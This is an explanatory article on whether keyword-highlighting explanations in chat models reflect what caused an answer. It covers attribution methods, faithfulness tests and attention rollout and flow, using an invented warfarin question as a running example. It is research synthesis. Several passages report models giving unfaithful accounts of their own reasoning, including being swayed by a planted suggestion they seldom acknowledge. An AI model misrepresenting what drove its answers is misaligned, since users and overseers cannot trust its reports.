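# Keyword-highlighting explanations in chat models: causal structure or surface cues

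## What a highlighted explanation is and what it could tell a user

A keyword-highlighting explanation marks some of the words in a user's query, or in a document the user has supplied, as the ones that mattered for a chat system's answer. Researchers call the marking a highlight or a saliency map. Each word usually has a number, called an attribution score, and the interface gives words with higher scores a darker shade. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025) traces saliency maps and similar techniques to work on systems that classify or recommend, where there was one outcome to explain. A chat model writes whole paragraphs, and it is less obvious which part of them a few shaded words explain.

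In an invented exchange, a user types, "My father takes warfarin. Can he take ibuprofen for a sore knee?" The system answers no, not without asking his doctor, because the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding. Under the answer, the interface repeats the question with "warfarin" and "ibuprofen" in dark orange, "knee" in pale orange and the rest plain.

The shading looks right, and a pharmacist would probably underline the same two words. That agreement would be evidence about pharmacology, but the user may want to know whether the model would have answered differently without the word "warfarin", and what the model did with that word.

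### From the question to the first word of the answer

A language model works on tokens, the units of text it reads and writes, each usually a word or part of a word. "Warfarin" may be two or three tokens, in which case the interface has to combine several scores into one shade. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that the model writes its answer one token at a time, re-reading the whole sequence to predict the next. So by the time the model writes "bleeding", its own "No" is part of the input, and shading only the user's question omits it. A highlight also has to explain a specific part of the output, because "knee" may have no effect on the "No" but a large effect on a later sentence about ice packs.

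Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises one after another. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens. For each token, the model computes a set of weights over the tokens in the text and uses them to build a new vector as a weighted sum (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, *Explainability of Large Language Models*, 2025). In a chat model, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

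After its last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. A standard formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If "No" has a logit of 5, "Yes" has a logit of 3, and every other logit is far lower, the probability of "No" is roughly e⁵ / (e⁵ + e³), or about 88 percent.

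An attribution method can explain the logit of 5, the 88 percent, or the gap of 2 between "No" and "Yes", and the choice affects which words are highlighted. The opening "Can" signals a yes-or-no question, so it plausibly raises the logits of "Yes" and "No" alike. A method that explains the logit of "No" would therefore highlight "Can", but one that explains the gap would not. Only an explanation of the gap addresses why the model wrote "No" rather than "Yes", a property that Herrera lists as contrastivity. If an interface shows only orange highlighting, the user can't tell which of these quantities it represents.

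### A weak claim and a strong claim

Someone who sees "warfarin" in dark orange could conclude that changing this word would change the answer. They could also draw the stronger conclusion that the highlight shows how the model got from the word to the answer.

The weak claim concerns what would happen under an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the input or to the model's internal state to see how the output changes. Suppose an experimenter replaces "warfarin" with something neutral and keeps the rest of the input the same, and the logits become 2 for "No" and 4 for "Yes". The gap has gone from +2 to −2, so the answer has flipped. This change in the gap is the leave-one-out effect of "warfarin". Its size depends on whether the replacement is a blank, the words "a tablet" or the name of another drug. The input used to represent the word's absence is called the baseline, and different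 baselines can lead to different conclusions about the same word.

For the strong claim one needs to know what lies in between. Here are two routes that a model might follow, with the intermediate states in italics:

- **Interaction route.** "warfarin" → *blood thinner*; "ibuprofen" → *can cause bleeding*; both → *dangerous together* → "No"
- **Caution route.** "warfarin" → *already on medication*; "ibuprofen" → *wants to add a drug*; both → *leave it to the doctor* → "No"

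Each state in italics is a mediator, an intermediate state through which an input word affects the answer. The mediators and the arrows among them make up the causal structure. On both routes, removing either drug name could change the "No", so an accurate highlight would be the same for both, with the two names in dark orange.

If the user replaced "warfarin" with the name of a drug that does not interact with ibuprofen, a model on the interaction route would answer yes, but a model on the caution route would still answer no. "No" is sensible advice for the father's sore knee either way. But the route matters a great deal for how much the user should infer from the next "No", because a model on the caution route would give the same warning about harmless combinations.

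A highlight that supports only the weak claim gives the user a surface cue, a visible word associated with the answer, without the steps that connect the two. This can still be useful. If "father" were highlighted in dark orange, and changing it to "mother" turned the "No" into a "Yes", the user would have learned something alarming without knowing any of those steps.

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what actually produced the output, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Herrera warns that language models can produce explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. This could easily happen with highlights, since any method that favoured rare medical nouns would have produced the warfarin shading, whatever the model had done. Herrera's definition of faithfulness also requires an explanation to reflect the "internal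 mechanisms and representations" behind the result, which amounts to the strong claim. By that standard, a highlight that correctly picks out the words that had an effect is at best part of a faithful explanation.

Atakishiyev and colleagues make a related distinction across the research field between local explainability, which deals with why a model gave a particular output, and mechanistic interpretability, which deals with the model's inner workings. Highlights belong to local explainability, but the evidence that would settle the strong claim mostly comes from mechanistic interpretability.

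Some mediators, though, are plain text outside the model's layers. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a user's question before sending it to a search provider. In OpenAI's example, a biotech researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target the protein CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after looking at the results, for "CHS-114 conference 2025". Neither "immunotherapy" nor "CHS-114" was in the question. In a second example, a user who once told ChatGPT that they are vegan and live in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, and the search may go out as "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". The word "vegan" could decide which restaurants the user sees, but highlighting words in the user's question couldn't reveal this because "vegan" isn't one of them.

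### Where highlights come from

Five kinds of procedure can decide which words get the shading.

- A developer can read off the attention weights, which the model computes anyway, and shade the tokens that received the most weight.
- Gradients, a tool from calculus, measure how fast a logit would change if a token's vector shifted very slightly.
- Removal methods delete, replace or suppress words, run the model again, and shade each word by how far the output moved.
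- A self-explanation is the model's own account of its answer: someone asks which words mattered, and the interface marks the words on the list that comes back.
- Citation systems attach a source to a statement in the answer, and some of them highlight the passage in the source that is meant to support it.

Only removal methods include an intervention on the words as a standard step. For the other four methods, the weak claim is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

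### What the main chat products offered in late 2026

The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot all documented links to sources, and several also documented summaries of the model's reasoning. None of the help pages discussed here describes highlighting words in the user's own query. A help page can leave out a small feature, but it would be unlikely to omit one that highlighted the user's question after every answer.

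Source links take much the same form across chat products. In ChatGPT, answers that use web search may carry citations, and a "Sources" button opens a list of the cited pages and "other relevant links". In August 2026 the button became harder to find for some users because it sometimes moved into a "More actions" menu, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* (2026). Anthropic's *Enable and use web search* says that every response that draws on a search includes citations, with relevant quotations where appropriate. Microsoft's *Bringing the best of AI search to Copilot* (2025) describes the addition of more prominent clickable citations and a "Show all" list in a side pane. In Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, the workplace version, citations appear next to the information they belong to, and Microsoft tells users they have "complete visibility" into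 the sources Copilot referenced.

A source link mostly helps a user check an answer's truthfulness, meaning its agreement with external facts or with its source, which Herrera treats as a separate dimension from faithfulness. Microsoft's announcement says that Copilot "shows you exactly where the information comes from", but the full list behind "Show all" also includes "related results". Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* is more careful, saying that its links may include content "related to parts of Gemini's response", which the model may never have used. OpenAI warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect and advises users to open the source and check that it supports the answer, which is good advice for judging whether the answer is true.

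Gemini once coloured text in its answers. An older Google help page, *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, describes a button that ran a Google search on the statements in a response and marked some of them green when it found similar content. The page adds that the linked content is "not necessarily what the Gemini app used to generate its response", so a user who took the green for an explanation of the answer would have misread it. Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, which presents the feature as an example of good interface design, treats the colours as a way to express uncertainty. Google's help page of October 2026 no longer mentions the button.

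Reasoning summaries come closer to the strong claim, at least in form, because they describe steps. Many current models write intermediate text before they answer; OpenAI's *Reasoning models* calls the units of this text reasoning tokens. The text is another mediator, since the model reads it when writing the answer. Users see a condensed version. OpenAI began to show more of its o3-mini model's reasoning in early 2025, after the rival DeepSeek-R1 had shown its own, and the example eWeek printed in *OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* is a summary. Google offers developers "thought summaries", which its guide *Gemini thinking* describes as summarized versions of the model's raw thoughts.

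Claude's app has an expandable "Thinking" section above the response. Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* says that the section holds a summary, and that reading it can be valuable "for verifying how Claude arrived at its conclusion". Anthropic's documentation for API developers, *Thinking*, gives some reason to discount that claim: no display setting returns the raw chain of thought, and a different model from the one that did the reasoning writes the summary. A user who wanted to check how Claude got from "warfarin" to "No" would be reading this second model's summary. It might well mention bleeding, but it couldn't show whether the reasoning it summarizes drove the answer.

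Highlights of the query itself appear mostly in developer tools and smaller products. Google's Sequence Salience is a tool for debugging prompts, and the German company Aleph Alpha built a highlighting method called AtMan into the service for its Luminous models. Both have far fewer users than the four large chat products.

Users can get one kind of keyword explanation by asking any of these systems to list the words in the question that mattered most. The system will usually give a list, but the companies do not vouch for it. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* cautions that Gemini "can misrepresent how it works", for example when asked how it cites sources.

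## How to test whether a highlighted word caused the answer

Highlighting methods can disagree about how much the same word matters. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four common methods to a model's classification of one film review as positive or negative. One method gave the name "eastwood" the highest score in the review, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth put it in the middle. A developer could not have used these highlights to determine whether the model was reacting to famous names.

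Highlighting the same words people would choose to justify a label doesn't show that those words caused the model's answer. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven datasets with such human markings, but treats agreement with them as a measure of plausibility only. On film reviews, highlights from attention weights matched the human markings better than highlights from LIME, a removal method (0.417 against 0.280, with random highlighting at 0.259). But deleting the top-ranked words lowered the model's probability for its own answer by an average of 0.187 with LIME's ranking and only 0.129 with attention's, so the words LIME ranked highest had more effect on the answer.

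The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also reports that methods that do well on tests of the model often miss the words people mark. This need not be a fault in the methods. Bastings and colleagues mention earlier findings that models trained on film reviews largely ignore the prose when a review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". A person would probably mark words such as "dull" and "wooden" in such a review, while an accurate highlight would fall on the rating.

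### Deleting the highlighted words, and keeping only those

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures that don't rely on human judgment. Both start from the probability the model assigns to its original answer when given the full text.

- **Comprehensiveness** = probability on the full text − probability with the highlighted words deleted. A high value is good, because it means that the answer depended on those words.
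- **Sufficiency** = probability on the full text − probability with only the highlighted words kept. Here a low value is good, because it means that the highlighted words nearly reproduce the answer on their own.

Suppose an interface highlights "warfarin" and "ibuprofen" in the question about the father's sore knee. For comparison, the experimenter also tests two words picked at random, "father" and "sore". The probabilities below are invented.

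| Input | Probability of "No" (invented) |
|---|---|
| Full question | 0.88 |
| "warfarin" and "ibuprofen" deleted | 0.40 |
| only "warfarin" and "ibuprofen" kept | 0.80 |
| "father" and "sore" deleted | 0.84 |
| only "father" and "sore" kept | 0.35 |

The drug names have a comprehensiveness of 0.88 − 0.40 = 0.48 and a sufficiency of 0.88 − 0.80 = 0.08. The random pair gets 0.04 and 0.53, much worse on both. Without the random pair, it would be hard to say whether 0.48 is a lot, since some models lose confidence no matter which words one deletes.

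A word can have low comprehensiveness and still be sufficient. If the user had added "He's on blood thinners", deleting "warfarin" might barely change the answer, because the other sentence carries the same information. "Warfarin" might still be enough to produce the answer on its own. So a small drop after a deletion doesn't prove that the model ignored the word.

Attribution scores are continuous, so the experimenter also has to decide how many words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues used the average number of words people had marked in each dataset. A method that highlights more words tends to score better on both measures, so *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) alters the same number of tokens for each method and adds a random selection of the same size.

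*Noiser* (2025) points out that deleting whole words also ignores how strongly each word is highlighted. "Soft" versions of the two measures blank out random parts of each token's vector, in proportion to its score. This makes comparisons between methods unfair, because methods spread their scores differently and so leave the model with different amounts of information. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for this by rescaling the scores until every method keeps the same expected amount.

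### Deletion curves and rank correlation

A deletion curve avoids the choice of a single cut-off. The experimenter deletes the highest-scoring word, then the next as well, and so on, and records the probability of the original answer each time. In the invented example, deleting "warfarin", then "ibuprofen", then "knee" might lower the probability of "No" from 0.88 to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.36. The drops from the starting value are 0, 0.43, 0.48 and 0.52, which average 0.36. A method that ranked the same words in reverse might produce probabilities of 0.88, 0.86, 0.55 and 0.36, with an average drop of 0.22. Both curves end at 0.36, but with the better ranking, most of the drop comes from deleting the first word.

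DeYoung and colleagues compute this average after deleting the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, draw similar curves for the chat models Llama 3 and Qwen 3. They remove whole sentences from the prompt, track the probability of the original output, and report the area under the curve, so lower is better in their results.

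Another test is to count how many highlighted words must be masked before the answer changes. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), a study of language model errors on realistic benchmarks, masking about two of the top-scored tokens was enough on average to make the model switch away from its wrong token. That makes the highlights useful for fixing a prompt.

Rank correlation is a stricter test because it checks every word. The experimenter measures the leave-one-out effect of each word and compares the order of those effects with the order of the attribution scores. A correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, and −1 means they are reversed. For example, the scores might rank "warfarin" first, then "ibuprofen", "knee" and "father", while the measured drops are 0.43, 0.31, 0.02 and 0.03. Only the last two words are in the wrong order, and Spearman's formula gives 0.8. Swapping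 "warfarin" and "ibuprofen" instead would be a worse mistake but would also give 0.8, because the formula uses only the ranks of the effects, not their sizes. The test takes a lot of computation for long documents, since the model has to run once for every word.

### Planting a cause

All of these tests infer the true cause from the model's reaction to altered text. In a planted-cue test, experimenters put the cause there themselves. Bastings and colleagues did this in 2021 with two older kinds of language model, BERT and an LSTM, on film reviews and on Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or harmless:

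1. They invented marker tokens that never occur in real text, and a rule such as "the marker #0 means negative, and #1 means positive".
2. They inserted markers at random places in copies of real texts, set the labels by the rule, and added these copies to the training data.
3. They trained one model on the mixed data and another on the original data alone.
4. They tested both models on new texts with markers. The first model got at least 99.7 percent right and the second got 50 percent, no better than a coin toss.
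5. They gave each highlighting method a precision score, the share of planted tokens among its top-ranked ones.

The fourth step makes the test convincing. The second model's failure shows that nothing else in the texts revealed the label, so the first model must have been using the markers.

No method was best in every test. Scoring each token by the length of its gradient vector reached a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of nine tests on BERT, but only about 0.5 in six of nine on the LSTM. Multiplying the gradient by the token's own vector found the single marker every time on the LSTM, but only 29 percent of the time in short film reviews on BERT. Details that an interface would never display also made a large difference. For example, Integrated Gradients needs a baseline, and changing it from an all-zero vector to BERT's mask token raised precision on the same film-review test from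 0.29 to 0.71.

Some of the planted rules used two tokens. In one, the label was negative if #0 came before #1 and positive if the order was reversed. A method can get a perfect score on this rule by highlighting both tokens, even though the highlights don't show that their order decides the label. So even a perfect score supports only the weak claim. Bastings and colleagues note that such scores do not reveal the model's logic.

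Their models were small classifiers with two possible answers, and their markers were artificial. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) uses a more natural cue, actors' names inserted into film reviews, but the task is still classification. Experiments on chat models have mostly put the cue in the prompt without changing the training. For example, Walker and Ewetz inserted filler sentences into multi-step arithmetic problems, so they knew which sentences a good explanation should not highlight. Neither experiment applies the 2021 design, which uses a pair of trained models, to a chat model.

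*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) gives some idea of what such a repeat might find. The experimenters planted a suggestion that "the author is in the wrong" and compared the answers with and without it. The suggestion noticeably shifted the answers of both chat models tested, including Google's Gemma-4-E4B-it, but the models seldom acknowledged it. The highest attribution scores, however, clustered on the question statement and on whitespace and delimiters. Indentation was the most frequent token type among the high scores, with 29.5 percent of its occurrences in the top 5 percent.

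Scores on blank space can reflect a real causal effect. In one example, making the edit at a high-scoring filler token moved the output towards the answer the model gave under the other condition. The token seems to have been a mediator, carrying information from elsewhere in the text. Highlighting it would be accurate but would mean nothing to a user.

### Agreement and validity

A more formal standard comes from Guide Labs, the developer of the language model Steerling-8B. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an attribution faithful only if it meets two conditions, relative to a stated set of interventions:

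- **Agreement:** the scores predict the effect of each intervention to within a stated tolerance.
- **Validity:** the model's training included inputs like the altered ones.

Agreement is stricter than rank correlation because it requires the scores to predict the size of the effects as well as their order. For a change in a logit, the condition is |observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ, where ξ is the tolerance and the predicted change comes from the scores alone, before anyone runs the altered input.

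The same arithmetic applies to the invented probabilities. Suppose a method gives each word its exact leave-one-out effect, which is the drop in probability when that word alone is deleted: 0.43 for "warfarin" and 0.31 for "ibuprofen". A user who adds the two scores would expect a drop of 0.74 from deleting both words, but the measured drop was 0.48. With a tolerance of 0.1, the scores are accurate enough for single deletions but not for the pair. Whether a highlight is faithful in this sense therefore depends on which interventions the user has in mind, and the orange shading doesn't specify them.

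Madsen and colleagues argue that the usual methods are not guaranteed to meet both conditions when applied to an ordinary model after training. Gradients describe the effect of a tiny change, but users care about the effect of removing a word, so agreement is in doubt. Removal methods replace the word with something that may not have appeared in the model's training data, so validity is also in doubt. Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B to restore tokens that had been randomly replaced with a mask token, so a masked word is a familiar input for that model. The standard Guide Labs has set therefore suits its own training method, but it is still reasonable. Even a highlight that met both conditions would establish only the weak claim about input words. The paper states that its guarantee covers specified attributions, not every part of the model.

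### Text unlike anything in training

With both drug names deleted, the father's question reads "My father takes. Can he take for a sore knee?" A chat model might reasonably ask what the user meant. The probability of "No" would fall because the sentence was broken, but the whole drop would be counted as the effect of the two drugs. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem because the altered input does not resemble the model's training data.

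Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the objection should be stated more carefully. For one particular trained model, they say, replacing the words undoubtedly lowered its confidence. But people expect a highlight to reflect what the model learned from data, and on inputs unlike its training data, the model's output depends partly on chance factors such as the random values its weights started with.

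One example is a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, the experimenter replaces it with the mask token and compares the two outputs. The training data never contained the mask token, so the model has learned no sentiment for it and its output for that token is arbitrary. Yet every word's score depends on that output.

Their remedy was to add a copy of every training example with the same label but between 50 and 95 percent of its tokens replaced. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and the models handled altered inputs much better. This would satisfy the validity condition, but it is little help for studying a finished chat model that one cannot retrain.

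Testers can keep the altered text natural, for example by replacing "warfarin" with "vitamin C". Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, consider every token that could stand in the same position instead of picking one replacement by hand. They weight each token by how well it fits the rest of the prompt and average the probability of the original response over all of them. They tried this on seven prompts and eight models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method works for large chat models. The method also changes what the score means, because other blood thinners fit the sentence about the father well, and the more weight they get, the less "warfarin" will seem to matter.

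### Tests that resemble the method

A deletion test may also give an unfair advantage to methods that work by deletion. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) reports a concern that such tests mainly measure how similar a method is to the test, and that LIME is likely to benefit. LIME did particularly well in *ERASER*, but the plain gradient length usually beat it in the planted-cue tests on BERT. The models and tasks differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

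Walker and Ewetz provide a closer comparison, though they don't present it as one. One of their methods scores a sentence by replacing it with end-of-sequence tokens, and their deletion test replaces sentences in the same way. On arithmetic problems with Qwen 3 8B, the replacement method slightly beat Integrated Gradients on the deletion test (0.195 against 0.204, where lower is better). They also inserted filler into the problems and measured how many of the original sentences received a roughly equal share of the attribution. Integrated Gradients did much better on this measure, scoring 0.582 against 0.230. With Llama 3 8B, Integrated Gradients lost on both measures. The second measure is also biased, because it assumes that the model needed every original sentence about equally.

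Hase and colleagues searched directly for the set of words with the best score, and beat the next-best method by up to 17 points on comprehensiveness. The words they found are an excellent highlight if the measure is sound, but with a flawed measure the search will find whatever combination of words scores well because of the flaws.

### Do these tests suit a model's own explanations?

In the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (July 2026), Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue that tests based on altering the input are unsuitable for self-explanations. They note that they have not evaluated their proposals empirically, so their case rests on reasoning and the studies they cite.

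Chat models are nondeterministic, so the same prompt can produce different answers and explanations. This makes a single run weak evidence, but an experimenter can read the answer probabilities directly or run each version of the prompt many times. If "No" came up 88 times in 100 with "warfarin" and 45 times without it, chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the difference.

Prompt sensitivity is a harder problem. Removing a comma can change an answer, so a change after deleting "warfarin" might have little to do with warfarin. As controls, the experimenter needs to delete a comma, delete some random words, and measure how much the answer's probability changes. A drop of 0.43 would stand out if trivial edits moved the probability by 0.05, but not if they moved it by 0.4.

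The paper also points out that a model may ignore the input and answer from what it already knows, so it may keep predicting a sentiment even after every sentiment-bearing word is removed. This looks more like a finding about the model than a defect in the test. If the model listed "warfarin" as important but still answers "No" when the father takes vitamin C instead, the paper concedes that this can count as evidence of an unfaithful explanation. The exception is when a second phrase carries the same information, as "blood thinners" did in the earlier example. The experimenter then has to remove both.

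Herrewijnen and colleagues' objection about unnatural text is the hardest to answer, because a damaged prompt can cause a model to refuse. Realistic edits reduce the problem. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a second language model to write the altered questions. For one medical question, both tested models' explanations frequently omitted the patient's mental status on arrival, although changing it had a relatively large effect on their answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues reply that text written by a model may contain hidden patterns that another model can exploit. That is possible, so the edits should be checked, but the test is still worth using.

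An experiment on the tests themselves gives better support for their scepticism. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edited facts in the models Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B-it so that the real reason for an answer was known. For example, an ordinary model should answer that two of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits, and so should a model edited to treat a countertop as a fruit and a grape as furniture. A good measure of faithfulness should rate the explanation that fits the model being tested above the one that fits the other model. The seven measures they tested often did no better than chance, though those with graded scores did better than those with only a yes or no.

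None of the seven tests deleted the listed words and measured the drop. That method would have trouble telling the two versions of the model apart, because both need all three nouns to answer, so a list of important words could be the same for both. Deletion can check such a list, but it can't check an explanation of the intermediate steps, such as "two, because grapes and kiwifruit are fruits".

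## Highlights taken from attention weights

Attention weights are the cheapest source of highlights, because a developer can shade the words without running the model again.

The calculation comes from *Attention Is All You Need* by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), which introduced the transformer, the design behind today's chat models. In each layer:

1. The model derives three shorter vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value.
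2. To decide how much one token draws on another, it multiplies the first token's query by the second token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. It divides the result by the square root of the key's length.
3. Softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. In a chat model, later tokens get a score of minus infinity, so their weight is zero.
4. The model multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds them all up.

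Suppose that at the end of the father's question, where the model is about to write "No", the scores are 3 for "warfarin", 2 for "ibuprofen" and 1 for "knee". If we ignore the other words, these scores give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Shading the words by weight seems to show what the model was reading when it answered. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention "could yield more interpretable models".

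A layer runs the attention calculation several times in parallel, in units called heads. The 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 has 28 layers with 24 heads each, so every position has 672 sets of weights, and the interface has to pick one or average them. A weight also doesn't indicate how large the value vector is. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* that attention reflects where a model attends and not what affects its output.

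### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention highlights are faithful. Most of their models were recurrent networks, an older design that processes text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. On film reviews, the attention weights had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with how much the model's output changed when each word was removed (leave-one-out effects). On distinguishing hockey posts from baseball posts, the correlation was 0.05 for one class and 0.14 for the other.

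Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and left the rest of the model alone. In one negative review, the original weights emphasized the word "waste". They found very different weights that emphasized "was" and gave the same output, 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Shuffling the weights at random moved the output by a median of only 0.006. They argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one is misleading.

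"Was" may have worked because the vector at "was" in a recurrent network already contains information from the words around it, possibly including "waste". Jain and Wallace suspected this kind of mixing because attention agreed much better with gradients in a simpler model that processed each word separately than in the recurrent one (about 0.65 against 0.37 on film reviews). The highlights would still be misleading, because an interface would shade "was" for information that came from another word. Chat models have the same problem because they mix information between tokens in every layer.

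In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that a model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights imposed from outside, separately for each text, are little evidence of what the trained model does. They also saw no reason why a prediction should have only one valid explanation.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments partly support their argument. On a news task, a model with equal weights on every word did almost as well as one with learned weights (0.960 against 0.964 on a standard accuracy measure), so it is unsurprising that shuffling the weights did no harm there. They also managed to train complete models that made the same predictions with different attention weights, though the weights differed less than Jain and Wallace's method had suggested. When they used the weights to guide a simple classifier that sees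 each film-review word in isolation, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights. The learned weights evidently contained information about which words were useful.

Much of the disagreement was about whether an explanation has to be faithful or only plausible. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the weak correlations convincing. That concession matters more than the rest of the argument to a user who wants to know whether changing a word would change the answer. Serrano and Smith (2019) took a similar middle position in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, concluding that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe indicator.

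Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested the question in models that generate text. They raised the attention on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24 percent and checked whether predictions improved. They found no effect in GPT-2 or the smallest Llama 3.2 model, and predictions may have got slightly worse in a larger Llama model. However, they confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while the null results concern words 40 to 90 tokens back. The experiment also provides little evidence about words like "warfarin".

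### Rollout and flow

One response to the mixing problem is to trace attention back through all the layers to the original words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed two ways to do this in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. Both treat the model as a network in which each attention weight links a token in one layer to a token in the next. A transformer layer also adds its result to each token's existing vector, so the token keeps some of its own information. To represent this, Abnar and Zuidema halve all the attention weights and add 0.5 to each token's weight on itself.

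An invented two-layer model has three input tokens: "warfarin", "knee" and the final question mark, which is the answer position. Information from "warfarin" can reach the answer position by three routes.

| Route from "warfarin" | Link weights | Product | Smallest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays put, then moves to the answer position | 1.0 and 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| moves to "knee", then to the answer position | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
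| moves to the answer position, then stays put | 0.1 and 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.1 |

**Attention rollout** treats each weight as the share of information that passes along a link. It multiplies the weights along each route and adds the products, which gives 0.38 for "warfarin". Multiplying the layers' weight matrices gives the totals for all words at once.

**Attention flow** treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the most that could flow from the word to the answer position. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. The three routes share no pipes, so the maximum flow is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5. In deeper networks the routes share pipes, and finding the maximum takes a special algorithm.

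Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout and attention flow on a small model that predicts whether a sentence needs a singular or plural verb. The final layer's raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with leave-one-out effects, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. But their model was an encoder, in which each token can draw on both earlier and later tokens. They warned that in a decoder, the type of transformer behind chat models, both methods would be biased towards the first tokens without a correction.

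Uncorrected rollout did poorly in later tests on decoders. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B a set of 350 questions about short passages and checked whether each method's top-ranked tokens included the answer. Rollout scored 0.147, barely above random highlighting at 0.113. Their own attention-based method, which favours tokens that receive strong attention in layer after layer, scored 0.601, so the weights contained the information that rollout missed.

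Pramanik and colleagues put an irrelevant story before the passage that contained the answer. Rollout had the lowest score of the ten methods on all four models, between −0.39 and −0.52, where a negative score means more of the attribution fell on the story. A bias towards early tokens would produce this result. The scale is puzzling, though, because several other methods score above 2 on a measure that, as defined, can't exceed 1.

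### Comparing attention with measured effects

Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, compared rollout and flow with the effects of replacing words. They used three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and 576 prompts held back from earlier exploration. Of these, 448 were artificial. A typical one listed records such as "river: M" among filler prose, and the model had to give the letter for one key. In two-hop prompts, the key led to a second word, which led to the letter. In first-value prompts, a key appeared twice with different letters, and the model had to give the first. The other 128 prompts were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs with one-word answers.

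In each prompt, Jin and colleagues chose 12 words, some relevant and some not. They replaced each word twice, each time with a different random word of the same kind, so the text stayed fairly natural. For the artificial prompts, they recorded how much each replacement changed the gap between the logits of the correct letter and a letter that was not among the options. For the Wikipedia questions, they used the log-probability of the answer. They took the average size of the two changes as the word's effect, and tested each method by the rank correlation between its scores and these effects. They finalized the code and the criterion for success before measuring any effects on these prompts.

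The table shows the average correlations. RIFT is the paper's own method, and "closeness" ranks words by how near they are to the end of the prompt.

| Task | Prompts | RIFT | Rollout | Flow | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step lookup | 283 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.08 | −0.11 |
| Two-hop lookup | 34 | 0.68 | −0.03 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| First value | 131 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| Wikipedia questions | 128 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.14 | −0.15 |

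Attention flow ranked the 12 words exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of the 384 Qwen3 prompts. A highlight based on it would have been darkest at the start of the text and faded towards the end, regardless of the content. The two-hop prompts had the relevant records right before the question, so this order was close to the reverse of the true one. The pattern was weaker but still clear in Llama. Rollout also favoured early words in both model families, though less rigidly.

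In one Wikipedia example, the question was what type of animal onlookers claimed was piloting a boat. The answer was "monkey", and replacing that word had the largest effect. RIFT ranked it first, while flow again listed the words in the order they appeared in the paragraph.

### Why early words score high

The bias comes from the number of routes information can take to the answer position. In each layer of a decoder, information can stay at its position or move to a later one. In a model with 28 layers, information from the token just before the answer position can move that one place in any layer, so it has 28 routes. Information from two places back can move both places in a single layer (28 ways) or one place in each of two layers (378 ways), so it has 406 routes.

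The number of routes from *d* places back through *L* layers equals the number of ways to divide *d* steps among *L* layers, which is the binomial coefficient C(*d* + *L* − 1, *L* − 1). For a token 100 places back in a 28-layer model, this is about 3 × 10²⁷.

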